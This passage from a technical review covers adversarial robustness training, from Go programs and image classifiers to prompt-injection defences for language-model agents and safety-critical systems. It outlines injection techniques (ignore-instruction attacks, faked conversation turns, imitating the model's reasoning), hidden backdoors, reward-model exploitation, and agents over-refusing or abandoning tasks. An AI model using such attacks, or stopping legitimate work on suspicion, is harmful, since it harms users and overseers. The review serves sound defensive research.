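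Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But the next attacker beat it up to 90% of the time, and another, trained separately with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, won 81% of games.

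They also built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. That program lost 78% of games to an attacker adjusted to it.

Most of these attacks used some form of the ring. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but each one was new to the hardened programs. The programs seem to have learned in training to handle particular rings without learning the general point that a ring can be captured.

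The training helped somewhat. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But more search did not solve the problem. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

KataGo's ordinary training already pitted it against an opponent playing to win. Tseng and colleagues suggest the problem may be that this opponent was always a copy of KataGo with the same blind spots. GPT-Red had a related problem when it trained against only one defender.

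### Broader attacks and continual retraining

Defenders of explicit training can reply that these failures come from training on too few attacks and then stopping. On this view, developers can fix them by training on many kinds of attack and retraining whenever someone finds a new one.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding the attack. Over their nine rounds, finding attacks used 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the program could train on. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could allow training on enough of them, perhaps even enough to defend a Go program fully.

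GPT-Red comes closest to this approach for language models, and GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on every held-out test. Wallace and colleagues also give a reason to train for many rounds. Simple attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions appeared early in self-play, but attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning appeared only after the defender had improved. A developer who stopped early would have missed some of the most effective attacks. PIPETTE currently makes only one pass, which He and colleagues acknowledge cannot reveal weaknesses that exist only in the hardened agent.

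Results from a deployed model are also encouraging. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and none broke more than 6.2% of the AgentDojo scenarios. Their own attacker broke more than 70% on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The two models differ in many ways besides their robustness training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from training on attacks.

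A broad collection can still have gaps, and a single gap may be enough for an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis express this as a minimum. If R_c is the share of scenarios in which a model holds out against the best attacker using technique c, then its robustness to an attacker who can choose any technique is at most

R = min over c of R_c

A test overstates R if it leaves out the technique with the lowest R_c. Even an attacker free to use any technique may not find the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios against a general attacker with 150 attempts. When the attacker could only use text that faked a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in 36%.

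Their attacker is designed to avoid such gaps by working through a catalogue of 34 techniques. It found successful injections for 31 of them against Qwen3.6-35B, compared with at most 22 for any of three other recent attackers. They have not yet trained a model on these attacks, so it is unknown how much the extra coverage would improve a defence. The catalogue also contains only techniques people have already thought of.

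A released model also stays the same until its next update, while attackers can keep adapting to it. Continual retraining can shorten how long an attack works, but it cannot protect users before the developer finds the attack. In Go, training a new attacker took far less compute than training the program it beat.

Useful training attacks become harder to find as the defender improves. He and colleagues note that their hardened agents may give a new red-teaming tool too few successes to learn from. A falling attack success rate during training can therefore mean that the model has become robust, or only that the attacker is too weak to find the remaining vulnerabilities. To tell these apart, developers need attackers that improve along with their models, and tests by outsiders who use different methods.

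## What explicit robustness training costs

Training against attacks takes extra data and compute, and it can make a model less accurate at its ordinary task. Researchers disagree most about the loss of accuracy, specifically whether better training methods could avoid it.

### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. For example, there might be 900 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1.

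A single weak feature has the right sign only about 54% of the time. The average of all 900 also has a mean of 0.1, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900 ≈ 0.033, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A developer who cares only about clean accuracy should therefore use the average and ignore the strong feature.

If an attacker shifts every value by up to 0.2, the mean of the weak features can fall from 0.1 to −0.1, and the average then gives the right label only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift lowers the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 at worst, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

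A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature still faces the conflict. The strong feature can point to "yes" while the weak ones point to "no". This happens for 5% of ordinary "no" inputs, where the strong feature is wrong, and for 95% of attacked "yes" inputs, where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If it follows the strong feature in a share q of such cases, it gets 0.95q of the attacked inputs right and 0.05q of the ordinary ones wrong.

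Tsipras and colleagues proved that robust accuracy in this task is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data would not raise the limit, which comes from the features.

The task also shows why robustness may not arise as a by-product. With slightly different numbers, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on the standard loss has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same classifier on attacked inputs gives 95% on both measures.

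### Whether real images force the same choice

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that an attacker can move an image by less than r. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then always right:

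1. Before the attack, the image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class.
2. The attack changes each of these distances by less than r.
3. The altered image is therefore less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances on four datasets, defining distance as the largest change in any one pixel value, and trained networks on each dataset with and without attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

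| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance between classes | Clean accuracy: standard | Clean accuracy: adversarial | Robust accuracy: standard | Robust accuracy: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.20% | 99.31% | 59.83% | 97.21% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |

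On all four datasets, the smallest distance is more than twice the budget, once a handful of duplicated or badly corrupted pictures are excluded. The proof does not apply to the classes that Tsipras and colleagues invented, because those classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off for images comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

Their argument has two gaps. The first is that a dataset is only a sample of the pictures people would recognise. No cat photograph in CIFAR-10 is close to a dog photograph, but there may be an image close to the cat photograph that people would call a dog. The human tests by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that such images exist. In about 280 of the 10,000 test pictures (2.8%), an attack within the usual budget made most people choose the same wrong class as the network. A classifier that agrees with people on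 both versions of such a picture can't also be robust on it, so a small part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 may be unavoidable at this budget.

The second gap is that a robust classifier may exist that no training method can find. The nearest-class rule in the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs artificial tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple method reaches perfect clean accuracy, to show that these two conditions don't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

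The table also shows that the distance between classes does not by itself predict how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training. Relative to the perturbation budget, classes are more than twice as far apart in CIFAR-10 as in SVHN, but clean accuracy fell by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and only 4 on SVHN.

The gap between training and test accuracy is a better clue. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and clean accuracy stayed well below that of standard training. As they argue, at least part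 of the trade-off therefore comes from the training method.

### The need for more data

A network that handles attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones may simply have seen too few pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each of the d input values has a small true signal hidden in much larger random noise. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. Learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly as

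n ∝ ε² × √d

where ε is the perturbation budget. If the number of input values quadruples, as when a picture becomes twice as wide and twice as high, the number of examples needed doubles.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the classifier learns its weights by averaging n labelled examples:

1. The true signal in each weight has size 1. The noise in each weight has a size of about σ/√n, where σ is the noise in a single example.
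2. On an ordinary input, the noise in the different weights mostly cancels out, so even one example gives a useful classifier.
3. An attacker moves each value against its weight, so the noise adds up instead. The attack can lower the score by about ε × d × σ/√n, while the true signal contributes about d.
4. To keep the damage below the signal, n must be larger than about ε²σ². In this model σ² is of order √d, which gives the formula.

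No learning method can do better in this model, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But the result depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Rounding every value to the nearer one removes any small change, and robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, which helps to explain why adversarial training has such small drawbacks there.

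The extra examples do not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from the web, and trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. The next table compares this method with two alternatives. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

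| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES on CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with 500,000 extra pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard training with the same extra pictures | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images improved both standard and robust accuracy, so more data reduces the trade-off. AutoAttack later lowered the second network's robust accuracy to 59.53%, which doesn't change this conclusion.

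On SVHN, where the extra pictures had true labels, using those labels instead of guessed ones added at most one percentage point. Using unlabelled data makes the requirement much easier to meet, but the pictures must be relevant. In a theoretical version of the problem, Carmon and colleagues found that if only half of the extra data is relevant, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. Adding more pictures also brings diminishing returns. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra pictures added only 1.83 points of robust accuracy.

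### Accuracy losses in current models

The fairest way to measure the accuracy lost to robust training is to compare networks trained on the same data. In Carmon and colleagues' results, clean accuracy under this comparison is 96.4% with standard training and 89.7% with robust training, so the robust network makes almost three times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Whether this is worth it depends on how common attacks are. If every mistake does equal harm, the standard network is better when attackers have altered less than about 10% of the pictures. If a mistake under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, that threshold falls to about 0.1%. Yang and colleagues similarly note that most inputs a deployed system receives are natural, and that a designer may give up robustness if it lowers accuracy too much.

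The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk since then but has not disappeared. The record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy, while the best standard networks are close to 100%. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard by 12.5 points. Larger networks and web-scale data raise the clean accuracy of robust models, but also that of standard models.

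Studies of language models mostly find smaller losses of clean accuracy, or none. In Canale's analysis, Pythia models of eight sizes became robust on the spam task while losing at most two percentage points.

Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve the ordinary performance of search and reward models. Their set-up made this likely, because they only used strengths of adversarial training that lowered the loss on ordinary held-out data compared with no adversarial training. Their results show that models can gain some robustness without performing worse on ordinary data, but not that this would hold for stronger training. They also cite earlier work in which PGD training made text-generating models more robust but less useful.

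When He and colleagues trained agents with PIPETTE, all four models completed about the same share of ordinary tasks as before. One model's share rose from 61.86% to 64.95%, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement on a benchmark of about a hundred tasks.

The evidence from the largest models is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues included over-refusal in their evaluation of GPT-5.6. The model is capable, so training on attacks clearly did not ruin it, but there is no version trained without attacks to compare it with, so nobody can say how much that training reduced its ability.

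One likely reason for the difference between images and text is that an attack on an image corrupts pixels that also carry useful information, so a robust network has to stop relying on some of them. An injected instruction in an email is usually something the agent doesn't need, so the agent can ignore it without losing useful information. Jailbreaks are closer to the image case, because wording that suggests a harmful request also appears in many harmless ones.

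### The compute bill

Adversarial training uses more compute than ordinary training, mainly because the developer has to attack the model before each update. An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the model's answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each step of a PGD attack also takes one of each. Ten attack steps and one update therefore take eleven pairs of passes instead of one, so a common rule of thumb is that ten-step adversarial training uses about eleven times as much compute.

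The rule slightly overstates the compute required. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations for their own set-up, which uses ten attack steps and the TRADES loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass in an ordinary update, but only about the same amount as the forward pass during an attack, because the attack needs a gradient for the image but not for the network's weights.

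| Part of one update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, with one forward and one cheaper backward pass each | 20 |
| The network's output on the clean picture, for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked pictures for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |
| Ordinary update, for comparison | 3 |

The total is nine times the compute of an ordinary update. By the same count, adversarial training with the plain min-max loss takes 20 + 3 = 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times the compute. These ratios are per update, and a robust model may also need a bigger network and far more data, which multiplies the compute again. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

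Developers can reduce the compute needed for robustness training in several ways. With one attack step instead of ten, an update with the plain loss takes the compute of five forward passes, or about 1.7 times as much as an ordinary update, but the network may learn to handle only the weak attack. AdvXL saved compute by doing most of its training on small images. For language models, attacks on activations take much less compute than searches over text.

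Another option is to begin with ordinary training. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean pictures first and switched to adversarial training later, keeping the total number of passes through the data the same. This cut training compute by 8–25%, with similar or better robustness and higher clean accuracy. The saving is about what one would expect if an adversarial pass takes nine times as much compute as a standard one, since replacing a tenth of the passes would then save about 9%, and replacing 28% would save about 25%. The researchers suggest that the first phase gives the network useful features that help it learn robustness faster.

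A larger network also takes more compute every time someone uses it. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a robust CIFAR-10 network could be half the size and perform just as well if it were trained on more data, which would take only about 10% more training compute.

For language-model agents, most of the compute goes to finding attacks. According to He and colleagues, the strongest search methods can need hundreds of runs of the agent for a single task, which makes them impractical for producing thousands of training examples. Training one model to write attacks spreads the compute over many tasks, but the total can still be very large. Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Part of that compute produced the defender's answers to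 draft attacks, which the training process throws away.

This is a very large sum for most developers, but OpenAI can use GPT-Red both to write training attacks for new models and to test those models, so the cost per model falls if it remains useful. The cost recurs, however, because new models resist GPT-Red's old attacks and OpenAI plans to keep training stronger versions. A narrow defence, such as that of Canale's spam classifiers, costs a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

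### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually train for as long as they like, because accuracy on new data keeps improving or levels off. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, a network gets worse at resisting attacks on new pictures, even as it keeps getting better at resisting the same kind of attack on its training pictures. They call this robust overfitting, and it is a separate problem from vulnerability to new kinds of attack.

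The table shows robust accuracy on test images at its peak during training and at the end. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and then declined. Cutting the rate more gradually made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and the peak was lower. Changing the network's size did not prevent overfitting either.

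The simplest remedy, stopping training early, works surprisingly well. With early stopping, the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES against the same attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over PGD training on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from when the researchers stopped training rather than from the loss they used.

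Stopping early saves compute, but it requires a developer to keep attacking the model on pictures held back from training. In the comparison with TRADES, Rice and colleagues used the test pictures to choose when to stop, which makes the result look slightly better than a developer could expect. They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, and none did better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabelled data, combined with a careful choice of when to stop, improved on it.

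### Uneven protection between classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training usually leaves large gaps between classes in both clean and robust accuracy, while standard training on the same data does not. The networks lost accuracy on the classes that were already difficult. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widens the differences between classes, even when the training set has the same number of images of each.

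Suppose a classifier has 65% robust accuracy on each of nine classes and 15% on the tenth. Its average is 60%, which would look respectable on a leaderboard. But if the tenth class is "person", the classifier may be useless for its purpose, and an attacker who knows about the weakness will exploit it.

The toy task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests one reason for the gaps. Adversarial training makes a network stop using features that are useful but fragile, and the network probably needs such features more to tell similar-looking classes apart than to recognise distinctive ones. For example, it may be able to recognise a ship from its outline alone but need fine texture to tell a cat from a dog.

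Developers can give the weaker classes more weight in training, or require a larger safety margin for them, as *To be Robust or to be Fair* proposes. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many later methods, including some that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class and one that trains directly for robustness on the worst class. A developer who needs every class to be equally protected has to measure each one separately and decide how much average accuracy to give up.

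### Over-refusal and abandoned tasks

A language model can become harder to attack by doing less. A chatbot may refuse harmless questions that resemble jailbreaks, and an agent may abandon a task because a document looks suspicious. To detect this, He et al. measure the share of tasks an agent completes without an attack and the share it completes during one.

Part of the problem may come from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Many methods give one score to everything the agent did in a task. Suppose an agent reads five emails, drafts a correct summary and then forwards a file because one of the emails told it to. A low score for the whole attempt discourages the reading and drafting as much as the forwarding. After enough such scores, the agent may learn to stop whenever it meets unusual text. PIPETTE reduces this risk by giving feedback on individual tokens, so training can discourage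 the harmful step and keep the useful ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt a lot of legitimate work when attacks are rare. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection and an agent wrongly stops on 1% of clean documents, it abandons about 100 legitimate tasks for every attack it encounters. Users may then turn off the protection or switch to a product that stops less often.

A chatbot that refuses a harmless question wastes a little of the user's time, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a booking unpaid or a file half edited. The PIPETTE results suggest that agents can become much more robust without completing fewer tasks, at least on the standard benchmarks. However, the ordinary tasks in those benchmarks may contain fewer suspicious-looking documents than a real inbox.

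### Strong attackers and hidden faults

To train a robust model, a developer may first have to build a powerful attacker, such as GPT-Red, which outperformed human participants in a recreated competition. Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent. GPT-5.5, with the same tools, did about as well on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

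Anyone who stole such a model, or built a similar one, could use it against systems that have not trained on its attacks. Older models are especially vulnerable. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training and found that they worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Training on these attacks can protect a company's newest model, but many customers still run older models or use other developers' products.

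Robust image classifiers carry a similar but smaller risk. Attacks on them are more likely to fool people too, so Bartoldson and colleagues warn that someone could use robust networks to make subtly altered pictures that deceive people.

Adversarial training can also hide a backdoor, a bad behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears in response to a trigger. This happens if the model learns to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of losing the behaviour.

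### Side benefits

Adversarial training can also improve a model in ways unrelated to attacks. Tsipras and colleagues compared which pixels most affect the loss of standard and adversarially trained networks. In standard networks these pixels look like random noise, while in adversarially trained ones they follow edges and other features that people can recognise. When the researchers allowed much larger changes than in training, attacks on the robust networks turned pictures into plausible examples of another class. These results make it easier to see what a robust network has learned, although the evidence is mainly that the pictures look more sensible to people. Some researchers also claim that robust features transfer better, meaning a network can reuse them more easily for a new task.

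With very little training data, adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy, because it acts as data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training pictures. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST. As they added more data, the benefit shrank, and eventually the standard network became more accurate.

Adversarial training has a more practical benefit for reward models. A language model in training can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model's scoring, for example by writing answers that get high scores without being good. It then acts much like an attacker, even though nobody intended it to. Tamber and colleagues found that using adversarially trained reward models reduced this exploitation and produced better-aligned language models. Robustness directly improves the reward model's ordinary task here, because that task is to score the outputs of a language model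 that can learn to exploit it.

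## Driving, medicine, aviation and other safety-critical uses

Robustness matters most where a failure can injure people or let an attacker into an important system. Real incidents would be the strongest evidence about these uses, followed by physical tests, simulations and digital benchmarks. But most commercial systems are closed, and people can learn little about training methods from an incident or a physical test on a production car unless the manufacturer explains how it trained the model. Comparisons of standard and adversarial training come mostly from simulations and digital benchmarks, which can't show how many accidents or break-ins either method would prevent.

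### Stickers on signs and pedestrians

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent production cars that read road signs with a camera. They used three published attacks to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or speed limit sign from the recognition system, designing each one against one of two public detectors. They then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph, three times for each set-up. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models other than the ones used to design them.

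One possible reason is that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. When the researchers showed a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still acted on it when they passed the spot. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack prevents detection 90% of the time on each. The attack hides the sign only if it works all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9^10 ≈ 35%. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once. Even if it works just 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

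Memory cannot explain all the results, however, because the car that failed had it, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The attackers also had no access to the cars' software, so a better-informed attacker might be more effective.

In a test reported in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper. Research detectors recognised the person with over 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but missed the person when it had an adversarial pattern on it. The detectors were not controlling the car, so the test doesn't show whether a complete driving system would have braked.

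*PBCAT* (2025) compares defences for person detection. Adaptive attacks using adversarial textures broke every defence that did not involve adversarial training. Training against small pixel changes also made detectors more robust to attacks that someone could carry out physically.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, studied a defence that comes with a proof. The attacker may put anything inside one square that covers 2.4% of the picture. The defence, PatchCleanser, runs the network on copies of the picture with different parts blacked out. It uses 36 overlapping masks, at least one of which covers the whole sticker wherever it is. If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no such sticker can change the defence's answer:

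1. With the covering mask in place, the network can't see the sticker. It gives the right answer and keeps giving it whatever second mask the defence adds.
2. Under another mask, the sticker may still be visible and cause a wrong answer. Adding the covering mask restores the right answer.
3. If the answers under single masks disagree, the defence accepts a minority answer only if it survives every second mask. Otherwise it uses the majority answer. The right answer always survives this test, and a wrong one never does.

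With a normally trained ResNet-50, this proof covered only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures of German road signs. One mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making the 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on pictures with random pairs of masks. This raised the share to 60.0%, but clean accuracy with the defence in place fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

Under actual sticker attacks, the retrained network with the defence had 85.7% accuracy, so its accuracy against the worst possible sticker lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The normally trained network did slightly worse with the defence (74.6%) than without it (76.6%). All the stickers were digital. The retraining used random masks and no attacker, so the worst case appears only in the proof, as with randomised smoothing.

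### Rain and snow

Someone could put a sticker on a sign, but every car has to drive in bad weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared training methods for this kind of distribution shift. They trained small road-sign classifiers on clear pictures alone, or on clear pictures together with altered copies. For some of the classifiers, a separate network G learned to add realistic weather to a picture. The training objective was then

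min over θ of E[ max over z in Z of L(f(G(x, z)), y) ]

where f is the classifier with parameters θ, and z describes the weather that G adds to the picture x, within a permitted range Z. This is the usual min-max objective with weather in place of pixel changes. A simpler version of the method picks z at random.

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% |
| PGD attacks on pixels | 54.0% |
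| Random weather, severe | 59.2% |
| Worst weather found, severe | 62.8% |
| Random weather, mild | 66.1% |
| Worst weather found, mild | 70.2% |

Training on weather chosen to cause errors helped, while training on pixel attacks (PGD) did not. For distribution shift, what the attacker can change during training therefore seems to matter more than whether there is an attacker. In the heaviest snow, training with either random or worst-case weather gave around 76% accuracy, compared with less than 70% for standard and PGD training. Random weather takes much less compute than worst-case weather because it needs no search.

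### Simulated traffic

An attacker in a driving simulator can control other vehicles instead of changing pixels. Real drivers rarely try to cause a crash, but searching for such attacks can find dangerous situations that seldom occur in recorded traffic. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) used 382 nine-second scenes of recorded traffic to train driving programs in a simulator and 98 others to test them. In the hostile version of a scene, another vehicle followed a path chosen to cause a collision.

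| Training | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| With attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| With attacks that a driver could avoid | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| With avoidable attacks aimed at current weaknesses | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Ordinary adversarial training helped even in normal traffic, although the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. But an attacker rewarded for collisions creates some that nobody could avoid. The program learns nothing about steering or braking from these, and they can make it too cautious. Mei and colleagues had a rule-based expert driver try the scenes, then adjusted the attacker to produce more of those the expert survived. In their comparison, unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, while the scenes stayed about as dangerous overall.

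*LLM-attacker* (2025) found a larger effect in similar tests. Training with attacks cut crashes by about half in both normal and dangerous traffic. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes reduced one planner's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%, so the benefit depends heavily on the system. Even Mei and colleagues' best program crashed in about one in eight normal scenes, so these research systems are far from ready for the road.

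### Medical images

In medical imaging, adversarial training improved robustness more clearly but also reduced accuracy on unaltered images more. For *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues trained networks on five datasets of small medical images, using either standard training or TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the standard networks' accuracy fell to almost zero, while the adversarially trained networks were 57–74% accurate. On unaltered images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2–12 percentage points.

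Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures with noise, blur, compression and other artificial corruptions. The adversarially trained networks did better on four of the five datasets. The table shows two of these, with accuracy averaged over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Pictures | Clean: standard | Clean: adversarial | Corrupted: standard | Corrupted: adversarial |
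|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

A hospital that receives few corrupted pictures would still do better with standard training. On these figures, the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are as badly corrupted as the test pictures. Mouton and colleagues did not try training directly on the corruptions, which might work better than either method.

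The gain under corruption differs from the result for rain, probably because noise, blur and compression mostly disturb the fine patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, while heavy rain also hides the visible shapes that a robust network relies on. The medical tests don't show how the networks would handle images from another hospital, which may differ in other ways.

In medicine, distribution shift is probably a larger danger than adversarial attacks. A new scanner or a different group of patients can make the classifier less accurate at any hospital that installs it. An attacker would have to alter a scan before it reaches the classifier, perhaps to support a false insurance claim, and someone with that access might find it easier to change the diagnosis directly.

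### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and advises whether to turn. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Research on these networks has mostly tried to prove how they behave, and there appears to be no direct comparison of standard and adversarial training for them.

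With only 300 hidden neurons each, the networks are small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof about every input in a given range. A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and adds up the outputs of two ReLU neurons:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The verifier must prove that the two neurons' total output never exceeds 0.3. Each neuron can output at most 0.2, so adding their limits only shows that the total is at most 0.4. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the total is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the first neuron outputs zero and the same limit applies. This proves the property for every input, whether an attacker chose it or it came up by chance.

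With 300 such neurons there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a verifier must rule out most of them without checking each one. *Reluplex* (2017), an early verifier, used ACAS Xu as its main test. Newer tools are much faster, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. They also point out that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a borderline answer can change when the network runs.

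Proofs about a network's individual outputs don't guarantee a safe flight. *DeepSafe* (2017) found adversarial examples in one of the 45 networks, although aviation experts considered them unimportant borderline cases. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, in which each turn changes the network's next input. They found the early version unsafe even when the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly, and the other aircraft only flew straight. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used similar analysis to verify the safety of two simplified systems of the same kind.

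In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a perfect network. They run the network on every entry of the original table and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table, called a safety net. During a flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. If the network gets 97% of a million entries right, the safety net needs only 30,000 entries.

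For one simplified system this reduced the total size almost a thousandfold, and for another more than tenfold, while still giving the right answer for every entry in the table. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft can be between them. It also assumes that the original table gives good advice.

### Malware detectors

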